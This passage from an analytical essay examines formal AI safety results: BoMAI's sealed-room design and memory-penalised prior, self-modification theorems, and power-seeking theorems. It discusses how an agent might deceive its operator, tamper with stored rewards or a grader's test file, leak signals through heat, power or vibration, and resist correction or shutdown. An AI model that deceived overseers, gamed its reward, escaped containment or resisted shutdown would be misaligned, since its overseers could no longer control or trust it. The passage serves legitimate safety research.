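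In the long run, BoMAI also earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Like the result about calling on her, this one needs the realizability assumption, here for both the environment and the mentor's policy. The comparison starts from whatever situation BoMAI is in, so if an early mistake has done permanent damage, the mentor would have to work with that damage too.

### Rewards stored in a computer

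The four-step argument describes the world, but BoMAI acts on what it believes about the world. Cohen and colleagues noticed that a very accurate agent could still believe something dangerous. The operator gives a reward, which the computer stores in memory. BoMAI might believe its reward is the number the operator gave, or the number the memory holds at some later time. If it believes the second, it has a reason to trick the operator so that, after he leaves, he starts a process that ends with somebody altering the memory.

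Cohen and Hutter later described the same ambiguity with the keyboard example. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities stays at its prior value under Bayes' rule, however many episodes pass. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent can behave badly even when the causal diagram describing it is correct and reassuring.

They therefore designed a prior that favours the harmless hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a program with two scratchpads. One is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. The other has ℓ cells and is the only one the program can use during an episode, when it produces the observations and rewards. The prior weight is multiplied by β, a number between 0 and 1, for every cell of the small scratchpad.

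An accurate program can leave the outside world frozen during an episode, because the room is sealed, and update it afterwards on the unlimited scratchpad. A dangerous program, in which reward depends on later tampering, must output the reward during the episode, so it has to compute on the small scratchpad what the operator will do after he leaves and how that will change the memory. If the accurate program needs 1,000 cells of the small scratchpad and the dangerous one needs 1,100, then with β at one half the extra cells divide the dangerous program's weight by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

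Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, also charge for a program's internal states, since twice as many states can hold one more bit. The weight is then proportional to

β^(ℓ + log₂ S) / (S² × N),

where S is the number of states and N is the number of programs with that many states. A program therefore cannot avoid the charge by keeping its picture of the outside world in its states.

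### The theorem and its memory assumption

Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that does not depend on the effects outside the room of the current episode's actions. Their safety theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true hypothesis does. They call this the Space Requirements Assumption.

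Given this assumption, the proof is short. The hypothesis BoMAI plans with eventually becomes as accurate as we like about what BoMAI actually does and, if β is small enough, very probably ends up using no more memory than the truth. An accurate hypothesis that wasn't benign would need more memory, so the one BoMAI uses must then be benign. Formally, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign hypotheses from some episode onwards approaches 1.

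The theorem does not give a value for β, but the proof indicates how small it must be. Suppose the true program has a one-in-a-million share of the weight at its memory size, and the designers want at most a 1 percent chance of failure. In the 2019 version, which penalises programs only for the cells they use, β must then be about one in a hundred million. Every cell that an accurate program needs then requires evidence strong enough to overcome odds of a hundred million to one. A harsher penalty therefore strengthens the eventual guarantee but probably delays it. The designers would not know the true program's share, so they could not calculate when β was small enough.

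As evidence for the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning programs. For each of ten simulated tasks, they chose the above-average neural network whose widest layer was smallest, and compared the size of that layer with the number of variables describing the task. The layer had 8 units for a pendulum task with three variables, 64 and 128 units for two moon-landing tasks with eight variables each, and 400 and 1,600 units for two walking tasks with 24 variables each.

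The trend fits the assumption, but the two walking tasks differ fourfold in memory at the same size. Several of the networks also estimate the value of actions rather than predicting the environment. The theorem needs a comparison between one environment and a larger one that contains it, and Cohen and colleagues had found no data on that. They offer the leaderboard only as a sign that experiments could test the assumption.

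An objection to the assumption came up in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the online thread where Cohen discussed an earlier version that penalized computing time instead of memory. When the operator decides on a reward, he thinks about what will happen outside the room. A program that predicts him may therefore have to simulate those events, and could use the result with little extra computation. Cohen replied that the operator will imagine only part of what an accurate program has to work out. If so, the dangerous program still needs extra computation, but the amount depends on how much the operator imagines.

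### What "eventually" allows

Another commenter in the thread argued that a long-run guarantee is easier to get than it seems. If BoMAI wrongly predicts that tampering will increase its reward, it will try tampering, and the result will be evidence against that prediction. It can make such mistakes only finitely often, so it would end up safe without any special prior. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof that does not rely on the agent having tried something dangerous first.

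His proof achieves this for accurate hypotheses, since the memory penalty excludes the dangerous ones without a test. Inaccurate hypotheses still have to fail in practice, and the theorem puts no limit on how long that takes or on what BoMAI does meanwhile. Cohen and colleagues expect the early period to be safe too. BoMAI should soon learn that an open door means no more reward, and the mentor can demonstrate this. Because BoMAI never sees the outside world directly, it should take much longer to learn enough about it to form an elaborate plan. They present this as an intuition, and it is a reasonable one.

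The commenter's argument also assumes that the test would count against the belief, but successful tampering would confirm it, as with the keyboard. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues mention in passing that all results in computer science assume this. The assumption is harmless for most programs, but here it rules out the event that the dangerous hypothesis is about.

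### Glass, vacuum and concrete

The argument also requires a room that no information can leave while the door is closed. Cohen and colleagues describe one they think a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves. The computer sits in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but not touch the machine. He types by putting his hand in the path of laser beams. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

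They make three assumptions about physics:

- Information travels through space only by waves in matter, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
- The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with his body and clothes.
- He cannot control any emission of massive particles that pass through glass.

They then consider how the operator might send a signal. Detectors outside could in principle notice him by the neutrinos he blocks, but a person blocks only about one every few years. Vibration is harder to rule out, because something solid has to hold up the glass box unless the room is in orbit. They suggest cancelling the vibrations in the support and masking the rest with random noise, but they leave the engineering unsolved. The theorem's diagram has no path to the outside, whereas this method, even if it works, only limits the operator to a small number of bits, and a single bit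 could matter if somebody outside were waiting for it.

A commenter in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* pointed out that we can prove an escape impossible only under some theory of physics, and a superintelligent system may have a better theory. Cohen was content to rely on such an assumption, which he thought extremely likely to hold for a person and a computer with a limited supply of energy.

The same commenter asked why the room has to be secure if BoMAI has no incentive to leave. BoMAI's lack of incentive depends on the room being secure. If a message could get out and its effects could come back before the episode ended, influencing the outside world might raise that episode's reward, and BoMAI would have an incentive to do it.

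### Effects that are not on the list

BoMAI's action space is the list of strings that the screen can show. A real computer also draws power, gives off heat, hums and emits radio waves while it works out which string to show. None of these effects is an action in the model, and no hypothesis takes them as input.

The published design deals with signals from the operator. The computer's own effects come up mainly in an exchange in the thread, where the commenter listed the power supply, cooling and air supply as possible leaks.

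| Effect | What the design does about it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The operator makes sounds or vibrations | Near-vacuums, damping and noise in the support | How to build the damping |
| The computer emits light, radio waves or sound | Outer near-vacuum and Faraday cage | How much still gets through |
| The computer varies its use of power | A cap on the power it draws | How low the cap has to be |
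| The computer gives off heat | Nothing specific | How the heat gets out, and what it could reveal |
| The computer disturbs its own memory | Nothing; the theorem assumes the computer is intact | Any change to the stored rewards |
| The operator acts on what he has read | Nothing; the episode is over | Harm that BoMAI did not aim at |

BoMAI itself has no incentive to use the heat or sound its computer produces, because it compares strings by their expected reward and does not choose how its processor carries out the comparison. A practical successor might differ, because developers would probably have to train it, and training keeps whatever internal process scores well, which could include one that works through a physical side effect. Cohen made a related point in the thread, saying that every approximation of BoMAI needs a fresh check because it might let in processes that pursue their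 own goals.

### Fitting the world to the model

Most of the repairs to AIXI and to the off-switch game change the model so that it leaves out less of the world. BoMAI's designers largely change the world to fit the model, by building a room in which the model's assumptions are true. This is like welding the hinges in the lock example. The advantage is that a physicist can check the walls without understanding anything about the agent. An off-switch theorem depends on the agent's beliefs and the human's judgement, which are much harder to inspect.

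Sealing the room does not determine what the agent believes about its reward, so Cohen and colleagues also had to change the prior. The guarantee also holds only while the room stays sealed. If someone runs a network cable through the wall, a premise of the theorem becomes false even though the code is unchanged.

The room also does not ensure that BoMAI's answers are right. BoMAI maximises the reward the operator gives, so it looks for answers that convince him. In the thread, a commenter imagined asking it whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, saying so would make the operator leave the room and end the rewards, so BoMAI would say no. The theorem does not rule this out. BoMAI might also convince him of a harmful but persuasive idea, which he then spreads. It would have no reason to seek or avoid that spread.

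Cohen and colleagues think people can correct deception by trial and error, because an agent with no goals outside the room leaves them time. A team that finds a flaw in one answer can go back in and ask for the best argument against the next. They take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI could threaten damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Their main reply is that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. This assumes that the operator stays calm and reasons well under pressure, which partly reintroduces the assumption of a rational overseer.

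The 2021 paper suggests two variants that might give better answers. In one, two agents argue opposite sides of a question in the same room, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the operator predicts some event after talking to BoMAI, and BoMAI is then scored on how accurate the prediction was. BoMAI assumes that its actions cannot change how the event turns out, so it has no reason to rig the result.

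### Strings that run as commands

Limiting the length of a string does not limit the effects it can have. Cohen suggested in the thread that an automatic system could replace the operator for some tasks. It would read BoMAI's string as the recipe for a protein, make the protein, measure it and give a reward. The list of possible actions would be the same, but the room would now contain a laboratory. He noted that this setup would rely more heavily on the room's walls.

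Language models also act by producing text from a fixed vocabulary. A chatbot that answers a single question fits BoMAI's model fairly well, because any further effect depends on what the reader does. But it may fit only for that conversation, since a developer can use conversations to train later models.

The fit is much worse for an agent with tools, whose text can run as a command, send an email or edit a file on another machine. These effects begin while the agent is still working and can affect the grade its work receives. Suppose a program grades a coding agent by reading a test file from a shared server. If the agent has access to that server, it can raise its current reward by changing the file. This agent is as short-sighted as BoMAI, but the second of the four steps is false for it. Making an agent care only about the current task therefore offers little protection if it can act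 on the outside world during the task.

Developers usually run such agents inside a container or a restricted network, the software equivalent of the sealed room. The isolation depends on permissions and settings, and one wrong setting can leave the agent a way out.

BoMAI's theorem applies to an agent only if a developer has closed every path by which the agent's commands could affect the outside world before it receives its last reward. This may be feasible for a self-contained mathematics problem, but an agent that books travel or maintains a company's servers needs some of those paths open to do its job.

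## Self-modification: harmless for a perfect reasoner, harmful for a fallible one

An agent that can run commands on its own computer may also be able to rewrite its own program, though it might not choose to. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because its future versions are more likely to achieve a goal if they still pursue it.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into theorems and found situations where it fails. In the paper's model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Unlike AIXI, the agent can therefore foresee a change in how it makes decisions.

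### Three ways to value the future

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that γ is 0.9 and good play earns 0.6 per step. An agent whose utility is 1 whatever it does has no reason to play well, so its play then earns only 0.1 by the original utility function. The agent can make a good move and use the bug in the same step. Its choice depends on how it values the future:

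| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Future | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug, and afterwards it may care only about keeping its new utility function. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop. But it might also not care whether anyone shuts it down.

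The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its moves, so it sees no difference between modifying itself and not, and may rewrite or damage itself by accident. Designers who treat an agent as separate from its environment typically build this kind. The realistic agent predicts that it would lose games after the change and judges those losses by its present goal, so it leaves the bug alone.

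### Why a perfect reasoner stays safe

The main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then every policy it later switches to also acts optimally by the original utility function in every situation the agent actually reaches.

Suppose an agent with an optimal policy could install a successor that would play suboptimally after one particular reply from the opponent. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so installing this successor would lower its expected utility. The successor it does install must therefore play optimally after every reply. The same argument applies to that successor's choice, and to the choice of each successor after it.

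Everitt and colleagues concede that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because the agent maximises the quantity that defines performance. The theorem's contribution is that all optimal policies are safe, including those that break ties arbitrarily. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent will not rewrite itself if it requires a strict improvement to do so.

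Each step of the proof relies on the agent choosing an optimal action. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the earlier result and includes the explicit premise that the agent has enough resources to calculate its best policy. In the 2016 paper, the premise is mostly built into the formalism, through the "arg max" that defines how the agent acts. Everitt and colleagues defend it by suggesting that perfect rationality may be the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach.

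The theorem also assumes that observations and utility do not depend on the rewriting itself. This assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to the agent's program, so an agent might gain by rewriting itself before the prediction.

"Harmless" here means harmless by the original utility function. If that function is wrong, a realistic agent resists correction. If the designers meant the function to improve as the agent learns, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove any routine that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar agent that avoids its user to preserve its reward function and keeps gathering rocks. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins.

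### Three imperfections that do not get worse

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the realistic agent but drops the assumption that it is perfect. Unlike the off-switch papers, which examined an overseer who makes mistakes, it considers four imperfections in the agent: a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, too much impatience, and suboptimal choices.

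With any of the first three, the agent still optimises perfectly by its own standards, so the 2016 theorem applies. Every successor does as well as the original by those standards, and self-modification therefore preserves the agent's error without adding to it.

The size of the loss follows from a short argument. Suppose the agent's estimate of any plan's value is wrong by at most some amount d. It may overrate the plan it picks by d and underrate the best plan by d, so it loses at most 2d. If its utility function is wrong by up to ε at every step, d is ε/(1 − γ). This table applies the bounds of Tětek and colleagues to some made-up numbers:

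| Imperfection | Largest loss at any time |
|---|---|
| Utility wrong by up to 0.01 per step, γ = 0.9 | 0.2 out of 10 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01, γ = 0.9 | 1.7 out of 10 |
| γ is 0.9 but should be 0.99 | 87 out of 100 |

A loss can be very large even if it doesn't grow. The impatient agent in the last row values about six good steps followed by nothing as much as about seven empty steps followed by good ones forever. It may therefore choose the first option and lose nearly all the good steps it could have had.

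The bound on a wrong utility function is also useful only for small errors. Carey's faulty robot valued solvent at 54 when it was worth −50. On that scale, ε is as large as it can be, so the bound guarantees nothing.

### How a small mistake in choosing can grow

The fourth agent knows everything it should but sometimes picks a slightly worse action. Its choices fall short of the best available one by at most ε, measured as a discounted total from the moment of choice. Tětek and colleagues prove that if the agent starts out this way, its average shortfall at step t is

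loss at step t ≤ min{ ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) }.

The second term is the most any agent can lose. The first grows exponentially because the agent discounts the future. A loss that begins at the next step is discounted by a factor of γ, so a program that may err by ε can install a successor that will fall short by ε/γ, which can install one that falls short by ε/γ², and so on.

Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it works and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, which is 1 percent of the maximum total of 10. The first program works and installs a second, which works and installs a third. This continues for 44 steps. The 45th program does nothing, and neither does any program after it. (This is the construction that Tětek and colleagues use to show that their bound is nearly exact, with numbers filled in.)

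| Step | Largest loss the theorem allows | This robot's loss from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 23 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 34 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| 45 | 10 | 10 |

Judged from the first step, working for 44 steps and then doing nothing is within 1 percent of perfect. If the first program had kept making every choice itself, the robot would have worked forever. The robot works perfectly until it stops, so an overseer could not see the problem coming from its behaviour and would have to read the successor programs.

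A loss can hide in an unlikely event as well as in the distant future. Suppose the first observation is a red light with probability 0.01 and a green light otherwise. The agent could immediately rewrite itself into a program that works after green and never works after red. A red light then costs it 9, but the expected cost is only 0.09, which is within its permitted error. This is why the theorem bounds only the average loss. (The paper's own version attaches the loss to the common observation, which would cost far more than ε.)

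Setting ε to zero gives the 2016 theorem, with a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues add that this version holds only with probability one, but this makes no difference if every observation has positive probability, as both papers assume.

Their result also weakens the defence of perfect rationality as a limit. The loss at any fixed step shrinks to zero as ε does, but for any fixed ε, however small, the bound eventually allows a total loss. Making the agent a hundred times more accurate delays that point by only about 44 steps if γ = 0.9, and by about 460 if γ = 0.99.

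### What the second theorem assumes

Tětek and colleagues list ten assumptions, and their result describes a worst case. It shows that keeping each error small doesn't guarantee good behaviour later, not that a typical agent will deteriorate. In the robot example, 44 programs in a row each make exactly the choice that leads to the disaster. They suspect that more natural patterns of error would produce similar growth, but they leave the probabilities to future work. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, and that no human corrects it.

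The result depends mostly on the assumption of exponential discounting, which Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2021) called "the culprit" when they presented the paper. If the designers cared about the future as little as the agent does, they would lose at most ε. The growth in loss matters because designers often care about later steps as much as earlier ones, and use a discount factor only to make planning manageable. If the agent instead counted every step equally over a fixed period, the same proof would show that its average loss stays below ε throughout. But choosing a plan within ε of the best is much harder over a long period than when later steps are discounted.

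This conflicts with a safety measure from the work on corrigibility. Nayebi's guarantee over many rounds holds only if γ is below 1/9, so that the agent has little reason to override its overseer for the sake of future points. But at γ = 1/9, an error of 1 percent of the maximum can grow into a total loss in three steps. The two results are compatible because Nayebi assumes that nobody changes the agent's utilities. Still, a designer who makes an agent short-sighted for safety has more reason to keep it from rewriting itself.

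An agent aware of its own fallibility might choose not to modify itself. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, an informal forum post, argues that an agent about as intelligent as a person would see that an improved version might not share its goals, and would refrain unless it could rule this out. Tětek and colleagues raise the possibility of such restraint as an open question, and point out that the agent could also err when reasoning about its own errors.

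### Has later work closed the gap?

Researchers call a property "tiling" if agents keep it as they change over time. Early work on tiling studied agents that must prove their successors safe, which Löb's theorem makes difficult. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility instead. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed web note, the theorem in that paper requires logical omniscience, another form of perfect reasoning, in which the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The note claims to remove this requirement by showing that an agent's estimation errors vanish on average as it learns. Even if the proof is right, an agent whose errors vanish on average can still occasionally rewrite itself badly, and one of those rewrites might be permanent.

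Self-modification can also do harm when every change is an improvement at the time. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies an agent that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. Such an agent may keep enlarging the model it learns with. A model with ten adjustable numbers can fit almost any ten data points exactly, so a good fit is no longer evidence that it will predict the eleventh. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), general guarantees about learning therefore survive only if a fixed limit applies to the capacity of every model the agent can reach by rewriting itself.

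Developers could also test each rewrite before the agent adopts it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if rewrites can be arbitrary programs, no test that always reaches a verdict can accept all real improvements and nothing else. A program could run the test on itself, then work badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. Limiting the running time and the number of candidates restores the guarantee, but only for the score the test measures. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this score rises every time while the true score falls. For example, a test that watches each program for 100 steps misses whatever happens later, much as an agent that discounts the future gives little weight to distant effects.

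*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes freezing the underlying model. The agent can change only a small add-on and the software around the model, and each change has to pass a check against a fixed error budget. A fixed budget might prevent the growth in error that Tětek and colleagues describe, where each program can pass on a larger error than its own, provided the budget measures the loss the designers care about. The frozen model and the check must also stay out of the agent's reach, which amounts to a new Cartesian boundary inside the machine.

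If the agent can also revise the check, any guarantee about the old check must be established again for the new one, as the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes. The survey describes the 2016 theorem as a conditional result about idealised agents and cites the 2020 paper as a study of bounded rationality. It lists as an open question whether goals and limits on behaviour persist when systems built on language models repeatedly revise their own methods of improvement.

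## Theorems that predict danger: the assumptions behind power-seeking results

Researchers also use theorems to argue that advanced AI would be dangerous, and these pessimistic proofs depend on their models as much as reassuring ones do. The best-known examples concern power. Omohundro's argument that intelligent systems will protect their goals is part of a broader claim called instrumental convergence. Some things, such as resources and staying switched on, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all pursue them. Sceptics reply that this reasoning attributes human ambition to machines.

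### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, gave the claim a mathematical form. Their model is a finite Markov decision process whose state the agent can fully observe. Instead of fixing one reward function, they ask what is optimal under most of them. They define the power of a state s as an average over many reward functions R:

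power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the expected return of the best policy starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets just for being in s, and the factor in front turns the discounted total into an amount per step.

Suppose a robot stands between an off switch and a door. The switch leads to a state called "off", which the robot can never leave. The door leads to a hallway with a kitchen, a library and a garage, and the robot stays for good in whichever room it enters. Let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1. "Off" yields 1/2 per step on average, so its power is 1/2. From the hallway the robot can pick the best of three rooms, and the largest of three such numbers averages 3/4, so the hallway's power is 3/4.

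If the robot maximises its average reward in the long run, only the final state matters. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are behind the door, so going through the door is optimal with probability 3/4. (This equals the hallway's power only because the rewards are uniformly distributed.)

A symmetry argument extends the result to reward functions that are not drawn at random. Take any reward function, say 9 for "off" and 5, 2 and 1 for the rooms. There are 24 ways to shuffle these numbers among the four states. "Off" gets the 9 in six of them, and the door is better in the other 18. More generally, if a reward function makes "off" the best state, swapping the rewards of "off" and the kitchen makes the door better. This swap pairs each shuffle that favours "off" with one that favours the door, so at least as many shuffles favour the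 door as favour "off". When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the reverse, whatever the starting reward function.

The general theorem assumes that one option offers a relabelled copy of everything the other offers. The choice between staying on and shutting down often meets this condition, because a machine that is off has only one future. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost ends the game, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run patterns. An optimal player therefore avoids dying immediately for most reward functions over the game's states, although few of those functions resemble the real score.

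Keeping options open can differ from seeking power, however. Turner and colleagues also describe a small environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The move to the lower-power state is nonetheless optimal for most goals, with probability 2/3.

### Which outcomes count as different

The figure of 3/4 depends on how the modeller lists the outcomes:

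| Description of the outcomes | Probability that the door is optimal |
|---|---|
| One "off" state, three rooms | 3/4 |
| One "off" state, the three rooms merged into one | 1/2 |
| Three "off" states the robot can choose among, three rooms | 1/2 |
| Three "off" states with chance choosing among them, three rooms | 5/6 |

Physics doesn't determine the right list, since a switched-off machine and a kitchen can each be in countless microscopic states. But two facts about the situation help.

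After a shutdown, the world may still develop in many ways, but the robot no longer chooses among them. If chance picks one of three aftermaths, "off" is worth the average of three random numbers, and the best of the three rooms is usually worth more. Splitting "off" into three lowers the door's probability to 1/2 only if the robot can pick its own aftermath, perhaps by choosing its successor before it stops. However we label the states, a running machine usually has more choices than a stopped one, which supports the direction of the theorem.

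The correct count of outcomes also depends on which differences matter to the agent's goal. A robot that cares only about the temperature of its battery may value all three rooms equally, in which case the model should represent them as a single outcome. If rewards are independent, knowing the value of the kitchen doesn't help predict the value of the library, which is false of most goals a person would write down. Counting outcomes correctly therefore requires some knowledge of the agent's goals, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to require so little.

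Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this argument by applying the same counting to a modified example. Suppose "off" is replaced by Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. With nine such states against three rooms, the same calculation sends the robot to Dreamland with probability 3/4. If Turner and colleagues accept this, designers can avoid the danger by offering their agents a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would find nine ways of counting sheep much alike, the number of states no longer predicts what the agent does, and the original case for expecting it to avoid shutdown relied on that number.

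Both halves of this dilemma have a reply. An agent that leaves to count sheep does no work, so its designers would discard that reward function and look for one that kept it at its job. Many of the functions they kept would also make shutdown unattractive. As for the second half, designers mostly want agents with goals in the outside world, and an agent can pursue those goals better while it is running. This is a good reason to expect some resistance to shutdown, but it relies on an assumption about goals, and Thorstad thinks the argument needs one.

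### Taking resources from a region

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier model in 2015 that concerns resources instead of options. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) describes it in detail. The universe consists of separate regions, and the agent maximises the sum of its utilities across all of them over a fixed number of steps. If the agent is indifferent to a region and can extract resources there that raise its total utility, every optimal strategy extracts some. If the agent cares about the region, but the region's condition can change its utility by at most c, every optimal strategy still extracts some when the gain from extraction exceeds c.

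Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with regions made of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by destroying a 1 and uses a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It values each region by its number of 1s times a weight. Suppose the region where humans live has weight 1 and another has weight 2. Each 1 the agent destroys in the human region gives it enough energy to create a 1 worth twice as much in the other region, so it keeps destroying 1s in the human region as long as the other region has 0s to convert.

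Thorstad objects that the designers set the weights. If they give the human region a weight of 3, resources flow towards people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that even an agent that gives the human region a high weight does not leave it alone. It fills the region with as many 1s as it can and burns the remaining bits for energy, and the inhabitants may want something different. The agent has to value the right arrangement of the region, and a large weight doesn't ensure that. Thorstad replies that the theorems do not show that human preferences are too complicated for a machine to capture, or that a machine's preferences would be independent of ours. He's right about the theorems, which take the agent's utility function as given.

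Thorstad also suggests simple repairs, such as multiplying the utility of each act by the probability that people would judge it non-catastrophic. This repair depends on an accurate estimate of that probability, and Carey's faulty robot, which misjudged the value of solvent, might misjudge the probability too.

### From open options to disempowered people

Catastrophe requires more than a tendency to keep options open. Thorstad points out that power can be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, and that agents can pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

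The model of Turner and colleagues contains only one agent, so there is nobody in it to disempower. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power comes at others' expense. Their definition of power also applies whatever the agent's goal is, so an agent that wants to save the whales gains power when it becomes better able to save them. Thorstad cites an argument by Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

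The pessimist's best answer is that only its reward function restrains an optimal policy. If disempowering people raises the expected return even slightly, the policy does it. Thorstad's honesty about banks comes from values he already has, and the dispute is over whether an AI system would have comparable values. But the theorem can't settle that dispute, because it covers reward functions with and without such values.

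*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for most goals. But it concludes that the claim may predict little, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. A law degree and a fishing boat, for instance, help with different aims. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with both sets of aims.

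### Shuffled rewards and chosen rewards

Real designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Thorstad imagines a man who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 shuffles of these numbers, he values one of the crimes most. That is 3/4, as in the robot example, but nobody would conclude that the man is probably dangerous, because he did not get his values by shuffling. How he would act on shuffled values matters only if he could easily have ended up with them.

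Turner and colleagues anticipated this objection. They say that some shuffles may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

How hard depends on how the designers' effort works. Suppose their care makes each shuffle that favours "off" w times as likely as each shuffle that favours the door. With n rooms behind the door, the robot shuts down with probability

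w / (w + n).

For a 99 percent chance of shutdown, w must be 297 with three rooms and 99,000 with a thousand. On this view, every additional option makes the designers' job harder. On Thorstad's view, a person who has learned not to harm others doesn't become more dangerous when someone points out a thousand more ways to do it, because the lesson covers them all. The disagreement is about whether training teaches general lessons or rules out bad outcomes one at a time, and neither model represents training.

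Designers can also choose the environment. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, is a claimed exception to power-seeking because its rewards end before any influence it gained outside the room could increase them.

Thorstad offers a conversation with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, as evidence that systems learn general lessons. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise an unwanted reading of its instructions, but is weaker evidence of how it would act. In Thaman's benchmark, the same model sometimes took illegitimate shortcuts, though these were far from catastrophic.

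### Optimal policies and trained systems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* concerns policies that are optimal for a given reward function, but people often cite it when discussing trained AI systems. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026) cites it in a section headed "Why Capable Systems Develop Self-Preservation Goals", although the theorem does not describe how systems develop goals.

A trained policy is rarely optimal, and the definition of power can count options that the policy would never find. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent whose number of possible actions has about ten billion digits. One state leads easily to either of two outcomes, while another leads to three, two of which each require one particular action. By their definition, the second state tends to have more power. But an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly discover only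 one outcome there, so the first state gives it more control in practice. They propose a version of power that averages over what the agent knows how to achieve.

The counting argument does not require optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the result to many other ways of making decisions and drops the requirement that the agent observe the whole state. In the robot example, even a robot that always picks the state with the lowest reward ends up "off" in only six of the 24 shuffles, and a robot that picks at random ends up "off" a quarter of the time. The result depends instead on the decision procedure being retargetable, meaning that changing its reward settings can redirect it from one outcome to another.

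This removes an unrealistic premise, but the conclusion still concerns most settings of the reward, and developers don't choose settings at random. Applying it to trained agents also requires that different reward settings produce correspondingly different goals. In a passage Thorstad quotes, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that they might, but call this speculation.

Turner has since criticized how people use the 2021 paper. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a policy trained by reinforcement learning does not, in general, aim at reward. Critics make the same objection to Cohen's argument about reward tampering. A later note limits Turner's claim to one common family of training methods. He has written that the 2021 paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal, and that he considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He still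 stands by the paper within its scope.

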